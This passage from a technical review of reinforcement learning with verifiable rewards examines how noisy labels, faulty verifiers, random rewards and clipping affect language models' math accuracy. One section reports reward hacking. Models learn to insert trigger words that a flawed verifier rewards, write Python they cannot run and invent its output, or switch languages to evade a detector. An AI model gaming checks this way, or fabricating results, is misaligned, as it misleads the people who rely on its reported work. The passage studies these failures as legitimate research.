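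These figures also suggest that contamination explains only part of the disagreement with Shao and colleagues. Linear interpolation between the two losses implies that correcting 16.4% of the labels would recover about 1.5 points, but the reported gaps on MATH-500 differ by about 4. Unless the loss rises steeply as the share of wrong labels nears 100%, other differences between the experiments must explain the rest.

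The accuracy of the model trained with wrong labels peaked around step 200 and then fell, while the model trained with correct labels kept improving until about step 600. The gap between the two models is therefore larger at step 600 than between their best checkpoints.

During training, the model earned an average reward 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones, because it already tended to make those mistakes. Its policy entropy was also 9% lower on average with the wrong labels. The model trained on them did somewhat better than the untrained model at pass@1, but its loss of diversity meant that it solved fewer problems when given more attempts, trailing by up to 6.1 points in pass@k at higher k.

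### Remedies that did not help

Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to plain GRPO on a dataset with 50% wrong labels:

- the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, using the true noise rate
- Dr. GRPO
- DAPO
- truncated importance sampling, which adds a cap on probability ratios to DAPO
- SAPO, which replaces the fixed clipping range with an adaptive one

None of these methods improved on plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all benchmarks at once, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct labels. They didn't raise pass@k either. *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR*, a summary from the study's sponsor, Bridgewater AIA Labs, adds that on AIME and AMC problems the methods did no better than the reward for boxed answers, even though half the labels were correct.

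The failure makes sense because none of these methods identifies which labels are wrong. A mislabelled question on which two of sixteen rollouts match the label produces the same rewards as a hard question that the model solves twice. DAPO discards groups with equal rewards, but this removes a mislabelled question only when no rollout matches the label, in which case the question would not have produced an update anyway. The forward correction assumes the same error rates for every question, but here J is 1 on half of the questions and zero or negative on the rest.

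The same pattern appeared with human mistakes. Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into SQL database queries, and found errors in 372 of them (62%). One author corrected each faulty example and another checked the correction. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, for ten passes over either the original or the corrected examples. On a test set with independently corrected labels, the models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. The forward correction gave no consistent improvement, and it made the result worse with GPT-OSS-120B.

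This is better evidence about real datasets than the mathematics experiment, because people made these errors during normal annotation. Part of the gap could still come from style, since the corrected training examples and the corrected test set may resolve ambiguous questions in the same way. Training on the corrected examples would then teach those conventions as well as better SQL.

### Labels that the model can and cannot produce

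Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, point out that a wrong label affects training only if the model can produce that wrong answer. They call a label inactive if the model never produces it (m = 0 in the formula above). Every rollout then gets a reward of 0, so the question contributes no update. A label is active if the model sometimes produces it (m > 0), and training reinforces the rollouts that match it.

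In practice the boundary is gradual. A wrong answer that makes up 1% of a model's rollouts appears in about 8% of groups of eight.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with groups of eight rollouts. For inactive noise, they replaced correct labels with strings that the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they used a wrong answer from the model's current rollouts as the label. Unlike a typical mistake in an answer key, an active label therefore always matched an answer in the group, and it could change from one pass to the next. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, where the untrained model scored 24.8. "Refined" is their method for replacing suspect labels.

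| Share of wrong labels | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, refined | Active, GRPO | Active, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

The two kinds of noise differ most clearly in the last row. With 90% inactive labels, the model learns from only 80 problems but still gains 11 points, whereas with 90% active labels it ends up worse than before training. In the middle rows they differ by less than 2 points, so the distinction matters less there than the theory might suggest.

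Random labels don't fit this account neatly. Zhu and Kang also trained on labels drawn at random from the integers 1 to 1,000. These labels are almost inactive, yet accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Zhu and Kang don't explain why random labels did more harm than using the model's own mistakes as labels. One possible cause is that nothing counteracted the occasional accidental match. Sixteen rollouts can contain at most 16 different answers, so in a batch of 64 questions, at most about one group on average would match its label. With no correct labels in the dataset, the whole update came from these matches, and an optimiser like Adam could still take sizeable steps. In the inactive runs of Yang and colleagues, by contrast, at least 80 correct labels supplied a useful signal.

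### Replacing suspect labels during training

Early in training, the model's accuracy on mislabelled problems rose almost as fast as on correctly labelled ones, and it lagged only later. Yang and colleagues explain this by the shared parameters: learning to solve one problem helps with others. They model the push towards the correct answer on a mislabelled problem as

$$\gamma(1-\rho)\,G_c - \rho\,G_n$$

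Here ρ is the share of wrong labels, and $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems. The coupling γ measures how strongly learning on correctly labelled problems carries over. The push is positive when

$$\rho < \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

If the advantages are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is one third. Above it, the wrong answers win.

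Their method, Online Label Refinement, uses the early period of improvement. For each problem, it records the most common answer among the eight rollouts and that answer's share of the rollouts. After a few passes over the data, it replaces the label with the current majority answer if the majority's share has been rising, with a regression slope above 0.05 per pass, and if that answer has held the majority more often than any other so far. In the run with 50% active noise, more than 90% of the answers chosen this way were correct.

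The theory assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong label. This assumption is doubtful for a dataset built from the model's own mistakes, such as Zhu and Kang's. If the wrong label is the model's usual answer, the majority vote will confirm it.

The reported gains also depend on the settings. At 50% active noise, refinement raised the average score by 6.4 points with the chosen slope threshold and starting time, but the change ranged from −0.1 to +1.9 points with the five other thresholds and three other starting times. Under inactive noise, the gains stayed positive across the same alternatives, ranging from 1.6 to 7.9 points. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the method added 1.2 points under active noise and 0.3 under inactive noise. The changes were mostly positive, but a new user would probably gain less than 6.4 points.

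TTRL, a method that ignores the labels and rewards agreement with the majority answer from the start, scored 36.9, slightly more than plain GRPO scored when half of the labels were wrong.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues studied verifier errors that carry over from one question to the next, whereas wrong labels are errors in individual questions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always determine the right answer, and planted errors in the verifier. Each model saw every problem only once, so it could not memorise a wrong answer and could learn only which features of a rollout earned a reward.

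They distinguish three outcomes by following the true accuracy:

- In a delay, accuracy stays below that of error-free training for a while but eventually reaches a similar level.
- In a plateau, accuracy rises but settles at a lower level.
- In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls, often to almost zero.

The table shows the results on 500 new problems after 500 training steps.

| Verifier error | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@16 | OLMo, pass@1 | OLMo, pass@16 |
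|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 86.2% | 16.2% | 75.8% |
| None | 85.6% | 91.0% | 93.5% | 96.2% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 89.2% | 87.4% | 92.8% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 89.4% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 88.8% | 93.0% | 95.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 87.4% | 54.3% | 70.4% |
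| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 90.0% | 54.3% | 82.6% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 21.2% |

Systematic false negatives caused only delays, because the model could learn to avoid them. When a verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. If the verifier rejects all answers in a subject area, the model cannot avoid the error and learns nothing about that subject.

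Systematic false positives caused plateaus and collapses. With the "Certainly" trigger, the model began its answers with the word and then solved the problem mostly as usual. Once nearly every rollout contained the word, nearly every reward was 1 and learning stopped. Qwen's pass@16 of 90.0% was close to the 91.0% from error-free training, so the model could still solve nearly as many problems within 16 attempts.

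With the "python" trigger, the model wrote code it could not run and then made up the output. Every such answer earned the full reward, so training replaced a method that sometimes worked with one that almost never worked.

### Predicting the outcome from the starting model

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words with a quantity called conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the set of rollouts that contain a trigger t, and $A_i^*$ the advantage that a perfect verifier would give rollout i. The conditional advantage is the average

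$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t} A_i^*$$

It is positive if rollouts with the trigger are correct more often than other rollouts for the same questions, and negative if they are correct less often. Together with the trigger's initial frequency, it largely predicted the outcome in 51 OLMo runs, each using a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
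|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that appeared with correct answers led to plateaus, whether common or rare. Phrases that appeared with wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common and did little harm if rare.

The model can earn the reward by producing the trigger or by answering correctly, and how quickly it learns each can explain this result. Rollouts with the trigger always receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 1 only when they are correct, so the gap in average reward is one minus the accuracy of the other rollouts. That gap is about 0.8 at the start, but it is only 0.1 if accuracy reaches 90% before the trigger spreads. A common trigger spreads early, while a rare one that accompanies wrong answers may never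 become common. A rare trigger that accompanies correct answers spreads along with them.

The same reasoning explains the results when the "python" trigger worked only some of the time. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. When it worked 50% of the time, neither model exploited it. Rollouts with fake code receive an average reward of 0.8 or 0.5 in these two cases, while correct solutions receive 1, so training eventually favors correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi attribute the lack of harm at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends on the true verdicts, so it does not change with how often the trigger works.

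The phrase experiment tested only phrases that each appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's rollouts, and each data point comes from one run of at most 300 steps. The three main outcomes are better established because they recurred with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, and were broadly similar under two other training algorithms.

### How a low error rate can ruin a run

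A verifier's error rate measured before training can be a poor predictor of final accuracy, as the phrase "reason step by" shows. The phrase appeared in 12.8% of OLMo's initial rollouts, and about 84% of all rollouts were wrong, so the false positive rate was at most about 15%. That gives a J of at least 0.85, yet training ended at 2% accuracy, with the model repeating the prompt instead of answering. A verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a J of 0.5, but OLMo still reached 87.4% accuracy with it.

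With planted triggers that the model could exploit, the false positive rate rose towards 100% during training, and J fell towards zero. The initial false positive rate matters less than how easily the model can trigger the error and what else changes when it does.

Reducing a verifier's error rate can even make the outcome worse. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the truth with one that accepted only one half of that range. The second verifier made strictly fewer mistakes, but both models did worse with it, especially OLMo. This is probably because the true answer lies at the edge of a one-sided range, so a model with imprecise arithmetic does better by aiming too high or too low, whereas in a symmetric range the true answer is in the middle and is the safest target.

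Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger did not harm it. With the "Certainly" trigger, it ended at a much lower accuracy than the base models did.

Using a perfect verifier on one training step in ten was enough that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the trigger still spread to nearly all rollouts. The faulty verifier then gave every rollout the same reward, so the model learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier.

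### "Good enough" or "destructive"?

In their titles, Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier "good enough", while Zhu and Kang call noisy data "destructive". Gupta and Joshi argue that the two results concern different kinds of error, which resolves much of the conflict. Plesner and colleagues chose anew which rewards to flip each time a problem came up, and they write in the latest version that their experiments do not model persistent blind spots. Zhu and Kang kept the wrong labels fixed, and many of these were answers the model already tended to give.

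Zhu and Kang go too far when they call the earlier findings of robustness invalid. The contaminated labels undermine Shao et al.'s result, but Lv et al. and Plesner et al. flipped rewards and did not use that dataset. Real verifiers seldom make errors like these flips, which limits how far the results of these two studies apply.

The measured losses are also closer than the titles suggest. Lv and colleagues lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, and Zhu and Kang lost a little over 3 points on the same benchmark with 50% wrong labels. The two teams differ more in their baselines. Zhu and Kang compare their scores with those from a reward for boxed answers, and on the harder competitions training with 50% wrong labels did no better than that reward. This raises doubt about how much the noisy labels helped. The same doubt applies to the result of Lv and colleagues,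 because rewarding stock phrases alone did nearly as well.

The type of error does not fully determine how much damage it does, because some recurring errors do little. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared two test suites for the same 250 Python tasks. The original suite has about three tests per task and accepts certain wrong programs every time. The other suite had about a hundred different tests per task. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct earned 8.37 points more reward during training with the original suite than with the larger one, but scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 other tasks, with a 90% interval from 0.74 lower to 0.42 higher.

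The effect was probably small for several reasons. All 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the new ones were checked, and only 48% were actually wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty new tests. The wrong programs also shared no common trick. The 55 programs in the largest group were all different, and the untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Exploiting a missing test in one task doesn't help with another, whereas "python" earned a reward on every sum.

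Training with either suite raised the model's score on held-out tasks from the same collection by less than 3 points, so even a loss of 0.74 points would be a substantial share of the improvement. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow when training continued to 800 steps, but the experiment covered only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A larger model might find a shortcut that works across many tasks.

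## Experiments with uninformative rewards: what clipping does

A verifier with a Youden's J of zero carries no information about correctness, so the theory of random errors predicts no improvement on average. But in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, setting each rollout's reward to 1 or 0 by a coin toss. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%.

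| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama 3 and OLMo2 models barely improved or got worse with random rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one.

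A coin toss says nothing about the answer, so any consistent gain must come from the training algorithm, from the model's existing abilities or from the benchmark. (A randomly chosen answer key is a different case, because it rewards the same answer each time a question comes up.)

### Code without a computer

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 60.9% of answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the gain.

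Shao and colleagues then made the untrained model begin every answer with a sentence proposing to use Python, which raised its accuracy to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 19.4. Rewarding the word "python" also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although the same trigger ruined the arithmetic runs of Egashira and colleagues.

Much of the gain therefore seems to come from a change in behavior that happens to work well for this model. This does not explain why random rewards would cause that change.

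### The case for clipping

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so when a coin toss decides each reward, every rollout has an expected advantage of zero. Correct answers gain no advantage on average even if most rewarded answers are correct, because most penalised answers are then correct too. Shao and colleagues looked instead at ratio clipping, which treats positive and negative advantages differently.

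Their program sampled 1,024 rollouts per step and divided them among eight updates, so the importance ratios had already moved by the later updates. Let μ be the average size of the positive part of the advantage. With random rewards, the average push on a token with ratio ρ is

$$\begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

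Whole-group flips at p = 0.5 produce the same pull towards the clipping range. Coin-toss rewards have no average effect inside that range.

Because the upper limit is relative, unlikely tokens cross it easily and receive the downward push, but very likely tokens can never cross it. Shao and colleagues argue that this keeps unlikely tokens from gaining probability and makes the model do more of what it already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes writing code, and its answers with code are more often correct. Llama models write no code, and OLMo2-7B-SFT writes it in 98% of its answers but is less accurate with it than without.

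The first version of the paper, from June 2025, left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of the February 2026 version presents clipping as the explanation.

### Runs without clipping

To test whether clipping causes the gain, Shao and colleagues switched it off in the code in some runs. In others, they chose batch sizes that allowed only one update per batch, so every ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. On average, none of these variants improved much, while runs with clipping improved consistently. However, the single-update runs made only an eighth as many updates, and the runs with clipping switched off varied widely, with some reaching high accuracy, which weakens the evidence.

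Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model, training problems, group size and learning rate, and got nearly the opposite result. Their runs without clipping often improved, and runs with clipping sometimes declined. They used different training software and a different prompt, which may explain part of the disagreement.

They also found that clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. From these figures, they derived that the unclipped objective is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction, and concluded that clipping cannot supply a meaningful learning signal.

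The size comparison does not establish this, because the larger term averages zero when rewards are random. Suppose clipping always pushes in one direction with a strength of 1 per rollout, while the random rewards push in random directions with a strength of 17. The total random push typically grows with the square root of the number of rollouts, so the two effects are equal after 17², or 289, rollouts. Shao and colleagues sampled more than that in every step. The comparison also uses the objective's value, but training follows its gradient. Clipping a token just past the limit hardly changes the value but removes the token's whole gradient.

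The runs are better evidence. Some models improve with clipping off, so clipping is not necessary for the gain, although it may have made the gain more consistent in Shao and colleagues' setup.

One of Shao and colleagues' own runs is also hard to explain by clipping. They lowered the chance of a reward from one half to one in a thousand, and accuracy still rose by 15 to 20 points. At that rate, only about one group in each batch of 64 contains a reward, and the others contribute nothing. If the program keeps each group's rollouts together in one update, little else in the batch can change the rewarded group's ratios before its update, so clipping should rarely occur.

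Removing clipping can make training unstable. Chen and colleagues used random rewards and no clipping to train R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Over the first 100 steps, the model gained 11 points on MATH-500, reaching 76.6%. About 50 steps later, its gradients exploded and its accuracy fell sharply. With clipping, the same model made comparable gains and its gradients did not explode.

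### How the two limits move entropy

Clipping affects policy entropy more consistently than it affects accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* separates the effects of the two limits. Under random rewards, one version of its result for the change in entropy at a given position in the text is

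$$\Delta H \;\propto\; p_{\text{low}}\,(S_{\text{low}} - H) \;-\; p_{\text{high}}\,(S_{\text{high}} - H)$$

Here H is the entropy at that position, $p_{\text{low}}$ is the total probability of the tokens whose ratios are below the lower limit, and $S_{\text{low}}$ is the average −log probability of those tokens. The other two symbols are the same quantities for tokens with ratios above the upper limit. The average −log probability over all tokens is H, so both brackets are positive if the clipped tokens are less likely than usual.

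The tokens that cross the clipping limits are mostly unlikely ones, because a language model tends to put most of its probability on one token. In a test with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training and at 92% of positions after 360 steps. A token with such a high probability cannot cross the upper limit. It rarely crosses the lower one, because a fall from 90% to 72% would require the combined probability of all other tokens to nearly triple.

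The pull towards the clipping range reduces entropy when it lowers the probabilities of unlikely tokens that have risen above the upper limit, and increases entropy when it raises the probabilities of unlikely tokens that have fallen below the lower limit.

The proofs assume a simplified model with separate parameters for every position, but the results of a direct test on a real network were consistent with them. The test, which used true rewards, made one ordinary update to Qwen2.5-3B, copied the complete training state, and then made the second update from that state with neither limit, either one, or both. The lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, and the upper limit reduced it by about 0.0015. With both limits, entropy was about 0.0009 lower than with no clipping. The upper limit also had the larger effect in full runs with random rewards and both limits set to the usual 0.2.

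A network with random initial weights spreads its probability almost evenly across tokens, so no token dominates. Training such a network on random rewards hardly changed its entropy. This supports the idea that the effect comes from the shape of a trained model's predictions and not from clipping alone.

This theory does not explain why entropy rose in the runs without clipping. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to a smaller effect of the updates themselves, which depends on how confident the model already is. With only two possible tokens, random updates lower entropy on average if the more likely token has a probability below about 82%, and raise it if the probability is higher. A very confident model already has little entropy, so random changes tend to make it less certain.

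The limits also matter when the rewards are correct. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave these averages over four mathematics benchmarks, with three training runs per setting.

| Ratio clipping | Average accuracy of 32 answers | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No upper limit | 38.2% | 58.5% |
| No lower limit | 35.6% | 50.2% |

Removing the upper limit left average accuracy about the same but raised the share of problems the model solved within 32 attempts (pass@32) by five points, a little over two standard errors. In a separate set of 15 combinations of limits, higher entropy was associated with higher pass@32 but had no clear relation to average accuracy.

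Lower entropy alone cannot explain the gains from random rewards, because a model that becomes more certain improves only if it settles on good answers. With clipping, random rewards reduced entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, but Shao and colleagues found large accuracy gains only in the Qwen2.5-Math models. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy and entropy sometimes rose together.

### Memorised problems and low baselines

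MATH-500 may be a poor test of Qwen models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, showed models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.60% of the time, and Llama3.1-8B did so 3.80% of the time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench problems released after Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the completion rate was 0.0% for both models. This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw many of the MATH-500 problems in pretraining.

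The contamination explanation also requires random rewards to make the model recall those problems more often. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that such training switches Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. Results on two competitions fit this hypothesis. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 20% of the AIME 2024 problems, and random rewards raised its accuracy on that competition by 10.2 points. It could complete none of the AIME 2025 problems, which were written after its release, and training with rewards based on anything other than the correct answers changed its accuracy there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. These figures are rough because each competition has only 30 problems.

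To rule out memorisation, Wu and colleagues created RandomCalculation, a dataset of new arithmetic problems with random numbers and operations. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on this dataset. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that the earlier gains came from contamination rather than mathematical ability.

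The test does not fully support that conclusion. Besides being new to the model, RandomCalculation problems can have answers a dozen digits long, and a model that is strong on competition problems may be weak at long calculations. Random rewards did not help on this one unfamiliar kind of problem, but that result does not distinguish memorisation from other reasons why they might help on MATH-500.

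Part of the gain may also reflect an artificially low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, a set of markers around the question, substantially lowers the accuracy of the untrained Qwen models. Much of the apparent improvement in Qwen2.5-Math-7B only restored the accuracy it had without the template. Shao and colleagues found that the untrained model was very sensitive to prompts, and that even irrelevant placeholder text could raise its score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared published baselines with official and standardised evaluations, and they list *Spurious Rewards* among the papers whose baselines they question.

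### Strong models and misdirected credit

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination cannot fully explain the gains, because a distilled Llama model also improved. They propose that strong models benefit because random rewards misdirect less of their credit.

Suppose $n_c$ of the G rollouts in a group are correct. Subtract the group mean from each reward and add up the results over the correct rollouts. A perfect verifier gives a total of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$. Coin tosses give a total that varies from group to group but averages zero. Chen and colleagues call the shortfall "damage". Its mean and variance are

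$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

In a group of 16 rollouts, the average damage is 4 when eight are correct and 0.94 when fifteen are correct. The variance falls in the same proportion, which could explain why accuracy fluctuated less in stronger models.

The formula does not explain why accuracy would rise. It is symmetric, so it gives the same small damage for a model with one correct rollout in sixteen as for a model with fifteen. Damage also measures only the signal that a perfect verifier would have provided. Even when the damage is small, coin-toss rewards do not, on average, push the model towards correct rollouts. Chen and colleagues also prove that in stronger models more of the damage comes from correct answers that go unrewarded than from wrong answers that get rewards, but this does not push the model towards correct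 answers either.

Their experiments do support a link with model strength. When they trained on past AIME problems, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved steadily at first, while the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated without improving much. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not make similar gains on MATH-500, though Shao and colleagues saw it improve after about 100 steps.

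The Llama result is also weaker evidence against contamination than it first appears. Chen and colleagues note that both the base version of R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the model it was distilled from show contamination on MATH-500. Training may also have raised the score by shortening the answers. R1-Distill-Llama-8B writes long solutions, and the experiment limited rollouts to 8,192 tokens, so a model that learns to finish sooner can score higher without reasoning any better.

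Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are compatible, since a model could write code more often, recall more test problems and finish more of its answers in the same run.

### The choice of prompts

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested whether the effect of random rewards depends on the training prompts. They drew each reward at random between 0 and 1, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo 3 on both a narrow and a broad set of prompts. Each model's narrow set contained 100 mathematics problems, and its broad set contained 10,000 prompts. The broad set came from real conversations with chatbots for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from a mixture of the model's own training data for OLMo 3.

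| Model and prompts | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, narrow | Stayed low | Rose on mathematics benchmarks |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, broad | Jumped at the first step and stayed high | Barely rose on MATH and fell on AMC |
| OLMo 3, narrow | Fell slightly | GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32% |
| OLMo 3, broad | Rose sharply around step 400 | All three benchmarks collapsed |

The OLMo 3 rows are for a version that had already trained on example answers. The narrow prompts made both models more certain or kept them certain, but only Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved.

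Frequent random rewards alone cannot move a model towards its usual answers. Clay and colleagues attribute the narrow result to such rewards, because a model samples its likely answers more often and they are therefore rewarded more often by chance. But as Shao and colleagues point out, these answers are also penalised more often by chance, and the two effects cancel on average. Random drift or clipping could still move the model towards its usual answers.

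The narrow set was also both less varied and a hundred times smaller, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Clay and colleagues hold that repeating the same few prompts drives the model towards its existing habits. Shao and colleagues' result suggests that repetition is not required, since their 300 steps used 64 prompts each, or 19,200 in total, drawn from a large collection of mathematics problems. The narrow subject matter may therefore matter more than the small number of prompts, but testing this would require training on 10,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 100 varied prompts.

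Random-reward training can raise a model's accuracy even when the prompts contain no real problems. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training an OLMo-2 checkpoint this way on questions made of random tokens. Accuracy on real, held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and put the answer on a final line. The outcome was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

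The questions and rewards contained no mathematics, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had, perhaps including the ability to format answers as required. The result also shows that random rewards can improve models outside the Qwen family, and that a study can miss these gains if it uses the wrong checkpoint or prompt.

### Clipping and wrong rewards

None of these mechanisms depends on whether a reward is correct. If a verifier accepts a single wrong answer in a group of sixteen, clipping limits how far one batch can move the model towards that answer, just as it would for a single correct answer. If the verifier accepts the same mistake in the next batch, training can reinforce it again.

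This may explain why ordinary clipping raised accuracy in El Mansouri and colleagues' runs with flipped rewards, while very tight limits lowered it. Limiting the size of each step keeps a few bad updates from doing lasting damage, but it also slows learning from correct rewards.

Clipping does treat likely and unlikely tokens differently. The upper limit restricts the update on a rewarded rollout sooner when its wording is unusual than when it is routine. This slows the spread of rare strategies equally, whether they work or only fool the verifier.

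## Experiments that reduce the weight of extreme rewards

If extreme rewards mainly harm training, methods that reduce their influence should improve it. Several papers from 2026 report such improvements. But changing the advantage formula also changes how far the model moves at each step, how strongly the KL penalty constrains it, and how much weight each prompt gets. Few of the comparisons hold these fixed, and many of the gains appear with rewards that have no extremes.

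### A median instead of a mean

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) studies groups of two to eight rollouts, which suit researchers with little hardware. In a group this small, one high reward raises the mean a lot. An answer that is better than the model's average can then fall below the group mean, and training makes it less likely. Kim calls this a sign flip. In groups of eight, deliberately flipping the signs of 5% of advantages reduced accuracy on GSM8K by about 4%.

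MC-GRPO replaces the mean with the median m, and the standard deviation with the median distance from m:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\mathrm{median}_j\,|r_j - m| + \epsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The program samples one more rollout than the update will use, so that the group has a single median. It then drops the median rollout, whose advantage is zero.

| Model and task | 2 rollouts, GRPO | 2 rollouts, median | 4 rollouts, GRPO | 4 rollouts, median | 8 rollouts, GRPO | 8 rollouts, median |
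|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 78.9 | 83.5 | 81.3 | 84.0 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 76.6 | 77.9 | 77.3 | 79.7 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 67.8 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 78.8 | 81.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 72.2 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 77.0 |

The average gain is 3.5 points with two rollouts, 2.4 with four and 0.9 with eight. Kim attributes the shrinking gain to the group mean becoming more accurate as groups grow. With two rollouts, the mean lies halfway between the rewards, so GRPO penalises the lower-scoring answer even if both are good. With eight, a change in one reward moves the mean by only an eighth as much.

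The extra rollout could also explain the gain, so Kim ran a control with Qwen3-1.7B that sampled the extra rollout but kept the mean and dropped the rollout with the smallest advantage. The control scored 79.7, 80.4 and 83.3 for the three group sizes, 1.4 to 3.9 points below the median version. With two rollouts, the median version took 1,521 seconds and outscored GRPO with four rollouts, which took 2,383 seconds. It is unclear how many rollouts the two-rollout run sampled per prompt, because Kim lists the same result once with three and once with four. Only three would match the control.

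Sign flips probably do not explain the gains on MATH-500. A correct answer there earns 2 and a wrong one earns 0, so the mean of a mixed group lies between the two and a correct answer never gets a negative advantage. A format bonus, which Kim describes as optional, would add more reward levels. Yet the gains are as large as on GSM8K, where a correct answer in a different form earns 1.5 and can therefore fall below the group mean.

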